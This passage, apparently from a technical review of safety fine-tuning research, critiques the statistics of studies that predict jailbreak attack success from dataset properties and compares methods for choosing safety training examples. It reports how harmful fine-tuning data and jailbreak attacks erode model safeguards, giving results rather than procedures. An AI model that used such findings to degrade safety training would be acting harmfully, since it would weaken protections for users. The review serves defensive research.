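| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| LLM-LAT (harmful) | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Circuit-breaking (harmful) | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

There is solid evidence that the two harmful datasets did a lot of damage. They had a similar effect on two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, where the ASR under PEZ rose from just over 20% to around 40% with LLM-LAT and above 50% with the circuit-breaking data. The Llama models kept almost all of their general knowledge, so the damage was specific to safety.

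The effect of the other four datasets is much less clear. The largest increase, 5 percentage points under GCG, amounts to four requests out of 80. Over all three attacks, each of the four models gave 48 to 52 harmful answers out of 240, compared with 45 for the original model. An ASR of 20% measured on 80 requests has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the spread between the four models' average ASRs.

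Pandey and colleagues also tested the models on 400 HarmBench requests without any attack. The original model had an ASR of 17.0%, and the four models trained on non-harmful data had ASRs between 17.0% and 17.75%. These ASRs differ by at most three requests, so there is almost no variation for a descriptor to predict.

### The thirteen correlations

For each descriptor, Pandey and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation with ASR. This correlation compares two rankings. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of dataset *i*, and there are *n* datasets without ties, then

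ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the descriptor and the ASR were unrelated.

| Descriptor | Correlation with ASR | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.714 | 0.0009 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.708 | 0.0010 |
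| Response toxicity | 0.701 | 0.0012 |
| Prompt type-token ratio | 0.613 | 0.0068 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.664 | 0.0027 |
| Response type-token ratio | −0.714 | 0.0009 |
| KL divergence between prompt and response | −0.414 | 0.088 |
| Response reading grade | −0.401 | 0.099 |
| Prompt reading grade | −0.303 | 0.22 |
| Prompt length | −0.246 | 0.32 |
| Response sentiment | −0.038 | 0.88 |
| Euclidean distance between prompt and response | −0.038 | 0.88 |
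| Cosine similarity between prompt and response | 0.038 | 0.88 |

Sentiment runs from −1 for negative wording to 1 for positive wording. The two distances and the cosine similarity compare the embedding of each prompt with the embedding of its response. Taken at face value, the first six rows imply that a developer could easily screen datasets by avoiding long, toxic, or repetitive responses and toxic or negative prompts.

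### Eighteen observations from six datasets

The p-values are much too small for a study of six datasets. The usual approximation converts a correlation into a *t* statistic:

*t* = ρ √((*n* − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

Pandey and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00087 for a correlation of 0.714, which matches *n* = 18 (*t* = 4.08). Their other twelve p-values also fit *n* = 18, so they most likely counted each of the six datasets three times, once for each attack.

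Running three attacks on the same model gives a better estimate of its ASR than running one, but the sample size is still the number of datasets. The legal dataset, for example, has the same mean response length whichever attack is used, and anything unusual about it affects all three results.

With *n* = 6, the same correlation of 0.714 gives *t* = 2.04 and a p-value of about 0.11, but this approximation is rough for such a small sample. The exact p-value comes from counting the possible orders. Six datasets can be ordered in 720 ways, and 98 of these give a correlation of at least 0.714 or at most −0.714. The exact p-value is therefore 98/720, or about 0.14, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

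A correlation across six datasets has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the thirteen descriptors reaches it. Testing thirteen descriptors also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by thirteen, which gives 0.0038. The smallest p-value possible with six datasets is 2/720, or 0.0028, so only a descriptor that ranked all six perfectly would pass.

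The descriptors may still be useful, because six datasets are too few to rule out a relationship. For example, the near-zero correlation for prompt-response similarity has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

### How much depends on the two harmful datasets

A short calculation shows how far the two harmful datasets alone could produce these results. They have the highest ASRs, so they rank fifth and sixth. Suppose a descriptor puts both in the correct position but orders the other four at random. The harmful datasets then add nothing to Σ *dᵢ*², and the other four add 10 on average. The expected correlation is

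1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35) = 0.714

This equals the highest correlation in the table. A descriptor with no information about the four non-harmful datasets would be expected to do just as well (ignoring the tie between the legal and cybersecurity datasets).

The mean descriptor values that Pandey and colleagues publish for each dataset support the same conclusion. For each of the six descriptors with a low p-value, a single cut-off separates the means of both harmful datasets from those of Alpaca, the legal dataset and the engineering dataset. No single cut-off does this for any of the other seven descriptors. The descriptors with low p-values therefore seem to be the ones that distinguish harmful answers from ordinary ones.

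Among the non-harmful datasets, the relationship between response length and ASR is reversed. The legal dataset has shorter responses than Alpaca and a higher ASR, while the engineering dataset has the longest responses of the three and the lowest ASR. These differences in ASR come from a handful of requests, so they are not a reason to prefer long responses, but they don't support the overall correlation either.

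Response length and type-token ratio may also reflect the same property, as their correlations are equal in size and opposite in sign (0.714 and −0.714). Pandey and colleagues suggest that more varied vocabulary in the responses may make a model more robust. But the ratio depends on length, so length could explain the result equally well. Computing the ratio on the first 40 words of every response would help separate the two.

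A more obvious explanation for the high ASRs is that both harmful datasets train the model to comply with harmful requests, which would raise ASR whether the answers were long or short. Length may still add to the effect. The circuit-breaking responses are three times as long as those in LLM-LAT, and they did more damage even though the two datasets have almost the same number of examples and similar toxicity. However, this compares only two datasets, which also differ in topic.

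None of the six datasets pairs harmful requests with refusals, as WildJailbreak does. A developer who applied the correlation for prompt toxicity to a dataset like WildJailbreak would reject it for its toxic prompts, even though it is meant to lower ASR. The correlations were measured on datasets that are either unrelated to safety or harmful to it, and they may have the opposite sign for datasets designed to improve it.

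### What the mediation analysis adds

Pandey and colleagues also ran a causal mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which does not. The cause here is a descriptor, such as prompt toxicity. The intermediate variable is drift, the change in the direction of the model's hidden states over 50 training steps:

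drift = 1 − cos(*hₜ*, *hₜ₋₅₀*)

where *hₜ* is the hidden state at step *t*. The outcome is the ASR at the same checkpoints, of which there are ten for each dataset.

For prompt toxicity, they estimate a total effect of 0.88, of which 0.82 passes through drift. They conclude that toxic prompts increase drift, which in turn increases vulnerability. For response toxicity, they estimate a total effect of 0.94, of which 0.84 is direct. They describe the direct effect as clarifying the link between harmful responses and successful attacks, but its p-value is 0.59, so the data are compatible with no direct effect.

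Extra checkpoints do not make up for the small number of datasets. Ten checkpoints for each of six datasets give 60 pairs of drift and ASR, but only six values of prompt toxicity. The causal interpretation also requires that no other difference between the datasets influences both drift and ASR. But the datasets also differ in whether their responses comply with harmful requests, which influences both. In this sample, compliance always occurs with high toxicity, so statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate their effects.

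The outcome measured at the checkpoints also differs from the one in the correlations. Pandey and colleagues used a stronger attack that changes the input embeddings directly instead of searching for words. It succeeded on 62.5% of requests before any fine-tuning. After 500 steps, it succeeded on 70.0% with both the cybersecurity model and the LLM-LAT model, and on 68.75% with the circuit-breaking model. Harmless and harmful data gave nearly the same results under this attack, although they differed greatly under the three word-based attacks.

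Drift also doesn't follow ASR closely. After 100 steps, the Alpaca and circuit-breaking models both had an ASR of 71.25%, although the circuit-breaking model's drift was about 26 times as large. The legal model's ASR fell from 71.25% to 57.5% between steps 300 and 500, while its drift hardly changed. Changing one property of a dataset and retraining the model would be far more informative than a mediation analysis of these six.

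### Predicting accuracy with whole-dataset scores

The evidence is better outside safety. Liang and colleagues tested 18 scores on six subjects, with 8 to 14 candidate datasets per subject. They fine-tuned each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on every candidate. They then used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely each score and the trained models' accuracy followed a straight-line relationship.

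Their own score, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), is the negative of a dataset's MMD to a reference set on the same subject, so a high DAS means the dataset resembles the reference set. The table gives correlations averaged over the three models and omits their signs.

| Subject | Candidates | DAS | Vendi score (BERT embeddings) | Strongest other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 14 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.59, reward model |
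| Mathematics | 10 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.79, reward model |
| Science | 9 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.72, required expertise |
| Medicine | 8 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.65, required expertise |
| Finance | 8 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.67, Superfiltering |
| Law | 8 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.52, MTLD |

The required-expertise score comes from a model trained to rate how much expert knowledge a text requires. Superfiltering uses differences in loss between a weak and a strong model.

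DAS did well in the first four subjects and poorly in the last two. In finance, its correlations for the three models had absolute values of 0.18, 0.57 and 0.14. Their average was 0.18, so one must have the opposite sign to the other two. Many of the other scores also changed sign between settings. A developer who relied on such a score in a setting where its sign was reversed would systematically choose the worse datasets.

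Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results in finance and law partly to the candidates, since only one of the eight datasets in each domain was about the subject. That cannot be the whole explanation, because only one of the eight medical candidates was about medicine, and DAS still reached 0.77 there. The researchers' other suggestion, that general text embeddings represent legal and financial conventions badly, seems more plausible.

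The samples are again small. With ten candidates, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.50 to 0.97. With eight, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Combining 18 scores, six subjects and three models gives 324 correlations, and about 16 of them would be significant by chance if no score had any predictive value.

Liang and colleagues also deliberately mixed datasets on the subject with datasets on other things in each group of candidates, so that the candidates would differ in usefulness. However, part of DAS's success may come from recognising which datasets are about mathematics, which a developer could see from their titles. None of the other 17 scores was a simple subject label, so the study does not show how much DAS adds beyond such a label. The two harmful datasets raise a similar problem, because a score can achieve a high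 correlation by separating easily distinguished groups even if it cannot rank the datasets within each group.

Accuracy also differs from safety as an outcome. Training on medical text generally helps with medical questions, so closeness to a medical reference set is a sensible guide to accuracy. Closeness in topic can be misleading for safety. Two datasets may have the same malware requests as prompts, with refusals in one and compliant answers in the other. Their prompt MMD to any reference set would be the same, but training on the refusals would lower ASR and training on the compliant answers would raise it. DAS is more likely to be useful for comparing safety datasets whose responses are all appropriate and which differ mainly in the requests they cover.

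A separate experiment by Liang and colleagues shows why a test on trained models is necessary. They used twelve automated methods to write new training data from the same source texts and added the results to Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly alone had an accuracy of 67.1% on a general knowledge test. Adding the data written from general web text lowered this to between 47.4% and 52.9%, whichever method was used.

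### When a developer maximises a score

A score that predicts well for existing datasets may fail once a developer uses it to build a new one. The Vendi score, for example, failed at very high values in the image study by Bilmes and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on many subsets of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Within each comparison, the subsets were the same size and the models saw the same number of training images.

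Earlier work had found that a gradient-based Vendi score correlated well with test accuracy. Bilmes and colleagues sped up the score's update for a growing subset by a factor of about 35,000 on average, which let them search directly for subsets with extremely high scores. Accuracy rose with the Vendi score up to a point and then fell. The earlier experiments had not included subsets with scores high enough for accuracy to fall.

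This matters because choosing data by a score means looking for extreme values. A developer who ranks ten existing datasets by diversity will probably stay within the usual range, but one who builds a dataset by repeatedly adding the example that raises the score most could easily end up outside it.

Another score, facility location, predicted accuracy better than the Vendi score and the other alternatives. For every example in the full pool, it finds the most similar example in the chosen subset, and then adds up these similarities:

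*F*(*S*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈*S* sim(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over all examples *i* in the pool, and *S* is the subset. A subset scores highly if it contains a close representative of every part of the pool. The Vendi score measures only how much the chosen examples differ from one another, so it can be high for a set of unusual examples that represent little of the rest of the pool. This may explain the difference in performance, although Bilmes and colleagues did not test this on text.

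Their finding may not hold for safety fine-tuning. They trained image classifiers and measured accuracy, and their gradient-based scores were not model-free. Their test images also resembled the pool, whereas a pool of safety data may contain few examples of the newest attacks. A subset that represented such a pool perfectly would still leave those attacks uncovered.

### A better test of safety descriptors

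None of these three studies predicts the safety of a model trained on a dataset not used in the analysis. Pandey and colleagues leave such a test to future work. It would need more datasets, stricter controls and a second outcome.

The datasets being compared should match the decision the descriptor will inform. A study of ranking safety datasets should include only safety datasets, and a study of screening general data should leave out openly harmful datasets. If a study includes both safety and general datasets, researchers should calculate a separate correlation for each kind. They should also choose datasets with a wide range of descriptor values, since random subsets of one pool are too alike to be informative. Bilmes and colleagues found that such subsets clustered tightly in both score and accuracy.

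About 40 datasets would be reasonable, 20 for developing the method and 20 for testing it. With 20 test datasets, a Spearman correlation of about 0.45 or higher is significant, and the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Datasets that share material should be in the same half. Otherwise, a descriptor chosen on one dataset could appear to predict the safety of another because the two contain many of the same conversations.

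Each dataset should supply the same number of training examples, and each model should train for the same number of steps. The datasets in the study by Pandey and colleagues ranged from 476 to 52,002 examples, so size varied along with the datasets' other properties. Even with equal numbers of examples, datasets with longer responses give a model more text to learn from, so it would be worth repeating part of the study with equal numbers of tokens.

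Every dataset also needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, which makes 120 runs for 40 datasets. The researchers should average the results for each dataset before calculating any correlation, so that each dataset counts as one observation however many seeds and attacks they use. Comparing runs with different seeds also shows how predictable the outcome is. If two runs on the same data often produce very different ASRs, no descriptor can predict the result of a single run.

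**Measuring the outcomes.** With 400 test requests, the standard error of an ASR near 20% is 2 points, less than half the error with 80 requests. The test should include plain requests as well as attacks, because a dataset may help with one and not the other. It should also measure over-refusal, which Pandey and colleagues did not measure. Otherwise, a high share of templated refusals might appear to predict safety when it only identifies datasets that make a model refuse everything.

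The researchers can try as many descriptors as they like on the first 20 datasets. They then fix one descriptor or formula, including whether a high value is good or bad, and calculate its rank correlation with ASR and over-refusal on the other 20. This removes most of the advantage a descriptor gets from being picked as the best of thirteen.

A correlation alone does not show how good the final choice would be. For example, five datasets might lead to ASRs of 8%, 10%, 12%, 30% and 45%. If one descriptor swaps only the first two and another swaps only the third and fourth, both have a rank correlation of 0.9. A developer who takes only the top-ranked dataset would get the best one with the second descriptor, but an ASR 2 points higher with the first. A developer who takes the top three would include the 30% dataset only with the second descriptor. The study should therefore also report the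 ASR and over-refusal of the data that each descriptor would select.

The natural baseline is the average result of about ten random selections from the same candidates, with the same amount of data. A second baseline should be a simple label, such as a safety classifier's estimate of how many responses comply with harmful requests. If response length predicts ASR no better than this label, there is little reason to use length.

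Testing whether long responses are harmful in themselves requires datasets built for the purpose. Researchers could create four datasets by pairing the same harmful requests with short refusals, long refusals, short compliant answers and long compliant answers. If only compliance matters, the two refusal datasets will lead to similar ASRs, and so will the two compliant ones. If length strengthens whatever the responses teach, long refusals should lower ASR more than short ones, and long compliant answers should raise it more than short ones.

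Finally, the researchers should repeat the test on at least one other model, because the results can differ widely between models. In Liang and colleagues' results for law, the correlation between DAS and accuracy had an absolute value of 0.50 with Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.17 with Llama-3.1-8B, on the same candidate datasets.

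## Choosing safety examples by similarity, diversity and difficulty

Researchers have tested methods for selecting safety examples more directly than they have tested whole-dataset descriptors. They use a score to choose part of a pool of safety data, train a model on that part and measure the ASR. The scores reflect different views of what makes a safety example useful. Some rank examples higher if they resemble the rest of the training data, one ranks them higher if they don't, and others rank them higher if they contain requests that the model still handles badly.

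### Keeping the examples least like the later task

Safety training often weakens when someone later fine-tunes the model on other data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests whether some safety examples make the training more durable than others. Its pool pairs 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a large open safety dataset, with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refuses such prompts.

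The scoring needs a chat model with no safety training. The researchers made one by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations. They ran every safety example and every example from the later task through this model, and used the final hidden state of the last response token as the embedding, *f*. The score of a safety example *x* is its average cosine similarity to the *m* examples *z* of the later task:

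*s*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*zⱼ*))

They ranked the pool by this score and took the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. For each subset, they trained the base model on the 52,000 conversations plus that subset, then fine-tuned it on the later task and measured its ASR on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests.

The score is an average, so it measures how close each safety example is to the centre of the later task's data. A safety example that closely resembles a few unusual Alpaca instructions can still rank among the least similar.

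The table gives the ASR for Llama-2-7B. "Mixed" means the later fine-tuning data also contained 3% safety examples from a separate dataset. The list task uses 100 Alpaca examples that ask for lists, and the harmful task uses 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Later fine-tuning | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00% | 6.67% | 6.67% | 3.33% |
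| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| Alpaca, mixed | 27.67% | 23.00% | 17.33% | 21.67% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% | 29.67% |
| Lists | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% | 69.67% |
| Harmful | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% | 64.00% |

The three subsets made the model about equally safe at first, and differences appeared only after the later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the ASR was 5 points lower with the least similar subset than with the most similar one. Judging by the percentages, the test had 300 requests, so this is a difference of 15 requests, which could easily be chance. The 10-point difference in the mixed setting is less likely to be chance.

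Using the whole pool was better still in most rows. A developer who can train on all 7,774 examples would gain little by discarding a third of them, at least with this model. The exception is the mixed Alpaca setting, where the 5,000 least similar examples did better than the full pool.

The method also failed in some cases. After fine-tuning on the harmful task, the least similar subset had the highest ASR of the three. With subsets of only 1,000 examples, the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 45.33% for the least similar subset, 48.33% for the most similar and 56.33% for the random one. The random result is slightly worse than the 55.33% for a model with no safety data, which suggests that a single run can vary by several points.

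Stronger support comes from running the 5,000-example comparison on five models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, with the same four later tasks and no mixing. The least similar subset had a lower ASR than the most similar subset and the random subset in 19 of 20 comparisons each. Most of these gaps are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent direction. The full pool beat the least similar subset in only 11 of the 20 comparisons, mainly with the two Llama models, so the advice to use the full pool is less well supported for other models.

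The researchers suggest that when the safety data resemble the later data, both activate the same parts of the network, and later training overwrites what the model learned about refusing. For models trained on 1,000 safety examples, the ASR after 15 steps of the harmful task was 83.33% with the most similar subset and 78.00% with the least similar. In the main results for the same setting, the final ASR was between 76% and 77% for all three subsets. The effect of similar safety data may therefore wear off faster without making the final model less safe on this task. The ASR doesn't measure which weights changed, so the overwriting explanation remains a hypothesis.

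### Selecting for relevance and variety together

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, recommend nearly the opposite. They start with a chat model that is already safe and assume that the fine-tuning data contain hidden harmful examples, up to 10% of the size of the legitimate task data. Their defence adds safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data, chosen to resemble the data.

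The relevance of a safety example is its similarity to the closest fine-tuning example:

*qᵢ* = max over *z* of cos(*xᵢ*, *z*)

In a first test, Chen and colleagues mixed grade-school mathematics problems with harmful BeaverTails examples. As the average relevance of the chosen safety data rose, the ASR fell from 68.8% to 11.4%, then rose to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94. They attribute the rise to redundancy, since the most relevant examples cover only a narrow range of harms.

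To balance relevance with variety, they use a determinantal point process (DPP), a way of giving each possible subset a probability that falls as its members become more alike. The method starts with a matrix *L* of similarities between all candidates. The probability of a subset *C* is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that covers *C*:

P(*C*) ∝ det(*L_C*)

For two examples with similarity *s*, the similarity matrix has ones on the diagonal and its determinant is 1 − *s*². The determinant equals 1 for unrelated examples, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0 for exact copies. For larger subsets, it is the squared volume that the examples' vectors span, so a near-duplicate brings it close to zero. The determinant penalizes duplicates more harshly than the Vendi score does, since one duplicate pair in a large, varied set makes the determinant zero but lowers the Vendi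 score only a little.

Chen and colleagues then multiply each entry of the matrix by (*qᵢqⱼ*)^β, which gives

P(*C*) ∝ Π *qᵢ*^(2β) × det(*L_C*)

The first factor favours relevant examples and the determinant favours varied ones. They set β to 4, which raises each relevance score to the eighth power. In their mathematics test, 69% of the candidates had a relevance above 0.9, and the high power spreads these scores out.

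Suppose a developer has to choose two of three safety examples. *A* and *B* both refuse phishing requests, have relevance 0.95 and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. *C* refuses a stalking request, has relevance 0.90 and has a similarity of only 0.3 to *A*. The pair *A* and *B* has a weight of 0.95⁸ × 0.95⁸ × 0.19, or about 0.08. The pair *A* and *C* has a weight of 0.95⁸ × 0.90⁸ × 0.91, or about 0.26. *A* and *C* are therefore roughly three times as likely to be chosen as *A* and *B*, even though *C* is less relevant than *B*.

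Searching every possible subset would take far too long, so the method builds a subset one example at a time, always adding the one that most increases the determinant given those already chosen. An example therefore loses its value once the method has chosen a near-duplicate of it.

#### The training method matters more than the selection

SPARD also changes the training procedure. After each ordinary step, it checks the loss on a safety example and, if the loss is above a set threshold, takes a corrective step that lowers it. Mixing safety examples into the data does not by itself guarantee this correction, because the other 97% of the data can outweigh them.

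Chen and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to compare selection methods with and without this constraint. The table gives the ASR averaged over four versions of the attack, each with harmful examples from a different source.

| Safety examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.93% | – |
| Random | 73.59% | 15.85% |
| Least similar | 82.11% | 58.82% |
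| Most similar | 74.62% | 16.51% |
| DPP | 74.90% | 9.45% |

Under ordinary fine-tuning, random, most similar and DPP selection all gave an ASR of 74% to 75%, though the random result comes from a separate baseline that also mixes in 3% of safety examples. The constraint lowered the ASR for every kind of selection, and DPP selection did noticeably better than the others only when the constraint was used. With random data, the constraint alone reduced the ASR by about 58 points, and better selection reduced it by another 6.

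Choosing purely by similarity did no better than choosing at random, even with the constraint. The benefit seems to come from combining relevance with variety. Training on the least similar examples worked badly with or without the constraint, and with it the ASR was more than six times that of the DPP selection.

These tests favour relevance in one respect, because the safety pool, the harmful training examples and the test requests all come from the same four datasets. One of those datasets has both a harmful and a harmless answer to each request, so the most relevant safety example may be a refusal of almost exactly the request that the attacker inserted. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack would have no such match in the pool.

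### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about similarity, but they use the safety data at different times. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, the model is trained on the selected examples only before the later fine-tuning, and examples that resemble the later data may be overwritten first. SPARD uses the selected examples throughout fine-tuning, so they can correct each harmful step, and examples close to the harmful data can correct those steps more precisely.

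The harmful data in SPARD's fine-tuning set is a less convincing explanation. The earlier study also included a purely harmful task. On that task, the least similar safety data did better than the most similar with four of the five models and worse with Llama-2-7B.

The scores also differ in how they measure similarity. One averages similarity over the whole task and uses only the last token's hidden state, while the other takes the closest match and averages the hidden states over all tokens. A safety example can be far from the average of a task but very close to one member of it, so it could count as dissimilar under the first score and highly relevant under the second.

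Chen and colleagues tested subsets chosen by low and high similarity, a method they credit to the earlier study. They added the subsets during fine-tuning instead of training on them beforehand, so this was not a replication. Their results for the high-similarity subset are also identical to those for their own closest-match score, to two decimal places on all four attacks. They most likely used that score for both, so the averaging method may remain untested in their setting.

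The results are therefore compatible. A developer preparing a model for a known later task has some reason to prefer dissimilar safety data, and one who adds safety data to that later run should prefer relevant and varied data. Nobody has yet shown that the two rules work together. The closest evidence comes from the mixed Alpaca setting, where training on dissimilar safety data first still helped when the later run included safety examples, but the researchers did not select those later examples by relevance.

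### When adding safety data makes a model less safe

Both studies gave every candidate a suitable response before selecting anything. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a developer uses a safety dataset without modifying it. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 examples of each task, drawn from either BeaverTails or Aegis, another open safety dataset. The table gives the ASR averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

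| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, longest responses | 50.2% | 56.7% | 86.4% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
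| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random BeaverTails examples left all three models less safe than adding no safety data, while adding the same number of random Aegis examples made all three safer. With Llama 3, the ASRs for the two datasets differed by 52 points. Adding a larger share of BeaverTails made the models even less safe, and adding more Aegis data sometimes raised the ASR again.

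This is close to a direct comparison of whole safety datasets, with the model, the tasks and the amount of data held fixed. For Llama 3 and Mistral, a random sample of Aegis gave a lower ASR than the best selection from BeaverTails. For Qwen, the two were nearly equal. These results suggest that a developer should rank the datasets before ranking the examples within them.

The harm probably comes from the responses in BeaverTails, not its prompts. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* used BeaverTails prompts with answers from a model that refuses, and the full set lowered the ASR from 63.33% to 3.33% before any later fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues had each chat model rewrite the responses in its own style, Llama 3's ASR with random examples fell from 59.2% to 21.5%, roughly its level with no safety data.

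A descriptor computed only from the prompts would miss this. The share of harmful prompts answered with a refusal is a more promising descriptor, and a safety classifier can estimate it without using the model to be trained. But comparing two datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, cannot show that this share predicts the ASR in general, because they also differ in prompts, length and style.

Response length, a strictly model-free score, performed very badly as a way to choose examples. Picking the longest responses from Aegis, an otherwise helpful dataset, raised Llama 3's ASR from 7.5% to 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that long responses contain more tokens without a stronger refusal, and that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. Another possible reason is that plain refusals are short, so the longest responses in a safety dataset are often the ones that answer the request.

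### Choosing the examples a model gets wrong

DataRx itself selects by difficulty, on the theory that a refusal teaches a model little if the model would have refused anyway. Zhang and colleagues first tested this by giving each model harmful prompts from Aegis and dividing them into easy ones, which the model refused, and hard ones, which it answered harmfully. They then replaced every response with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the model on one group or the other. Training on the hard prompts led to a lower ASR for all three models. Because the responses were identical, the advantage must come from the prompts.

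Their full method replaces this split with a continuous score. It begins with 100 harmful requests from 20 categories, each paired with both a refusal and a compliant answer. For every layer of the model, the developer averages the hidden states of the refusals to get a centre *C_r*, and those of the compliant answers to get a centre *C_c*. The refusal score of any prompt-response pair *d*, with hidden state *h*(*d*), is

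*s*(*d*) = cos(*h*(*d*), *C_r*) − cos(*h*(*d*), *C_c*)

averaged over all layers. A positive score means that the pair looks more like a refusal than like compliance.

The developer then has the model answer each candidate prompt itself, and compares that answer with the response in the dataset:

safety adaptation score = *s*(prompt, dataset response) − *s*(prompt, model's own answer)

Suppose the dataset's response to a request has a refusal score of 0.30. If the model already refuses, with a score of 0.28, the difference is 0.02 and the example ranks low. If the model complies, with a score of −0.15, the difference is 0.45 and the example ranks high. An example whose dataset response is compliant also ranks low, which helps protect against bad data.

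Comparing the dataset response with the model's own answer worked better than scoring the dataset response alone. With 100 selected examples, it lowered the average ASR by about 1 to 5 points in all six combinations of model and dataset, for instance from 3.36% to 0.67% for Llama 3 with Aegis.

The much larger gap between DataRx and random BeaverTails examples has another likely cause. DataRx chooses only from harmful requests paired with refusals, and Zhang and colleagues do not say that the random baseline was restricted in the same way. The balanced-refusal method helps separate the effect of this restriction from the effect of how DataRx chooses among the refusals. It uses one safety classifier to find refusals of harmful requests and another to label the type of harm, then samples equally from each type. This method does not use the model to be trained, yet on BeaverTails it achieved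 64% to 73% of DataRx's improvement over random selection. Most of the benefit on this dataset may therefore come from removing unsuitable responses, which an external classifier can do.

Another version of the balanced method picks the most typical examples in each category, those whose sentence embeddings are closest to the category's average. With BeaverTails, this was slightly worse than random sampling within categories for two of the three models. Typical examples are probably alike, so choosing them reduces variety somewhat.

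Choosing examples by difficulty can also increase over-refusal. On GSM8K, a mathematics task, Zhang and colleagues found that lower ASRs generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. None of the scores here measures that risk, so developers have to control it through the balance between harmful and harmless examples.

Gupta and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty more directly, as the share of 64 answers that classifiers label harmful. DataRx needs only one answer per prompt, but a single answer is a noisy measure of the model's behavior. If the model fails on a prompt one time in five, the prompt will usually look easy from one answer.

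*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Some of these models seem ready to refuse while they reason about a harmful request, but the refusal signal in their hidden states drops sharply just before the answer begins. The method selects the examples with the largest drop. Training on about 700 of 40,000 examples gave safety gains comparable to training on the full set. The study also compared selection by keywords and by a safety classifier.

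### Building a small dataset from many sources

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a similarly small dataset without using scores from the model to be trained. They collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates by comparing shared n-grams, word frequencies (with rare words given more weight) and sentence embeddings. This left 40,961 prompts, so more than nine in ten of the originals were repeats or close variants.

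They then created new responses. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more of eight harm categories, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a chain of thought and an answer based on the written policies for those categories. GPT-4o scored each response out of 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.

The last step reduced these to 1,000 while keeping the mix balanced. The method gives each example a discard score and repeatedly removes an example with the highest score. The score is *p_s* × *p_c*, where *p_s* is the share of the remaining data from the example's source and *p_c* is the share in its harm category. If either share is below average, the score is zero. An example from a source with 30% of the data and a category with 25% therefore scores 0.075, while an example from a rare source scores zero and is kept, however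 common its category.

The researchers fine-tuned reasoning models on the final dataset and compared this dataset with two others: 1,000 of their own examples that had middling GPT-4o scores, and SafeChain, an earlier dataset of safety reasoning. The table gives two models' average safety rates, meaning the share of test requests they answered safely.

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
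|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 examples with middling scores, 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added 3.5 to 5 points, but 1,000 STAR-1 examples did far better than the larger SafeChain set. STAR-1 also has different prompts and newly written responses, so this result does not isolate the effect of selection. The comparison of high-scoring and middling examples comes closest to isolating the effect of the score. The high-scoring examples did better by 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one, but the comparison does not show how much better they would do than a random 1,000 of the 40,961.

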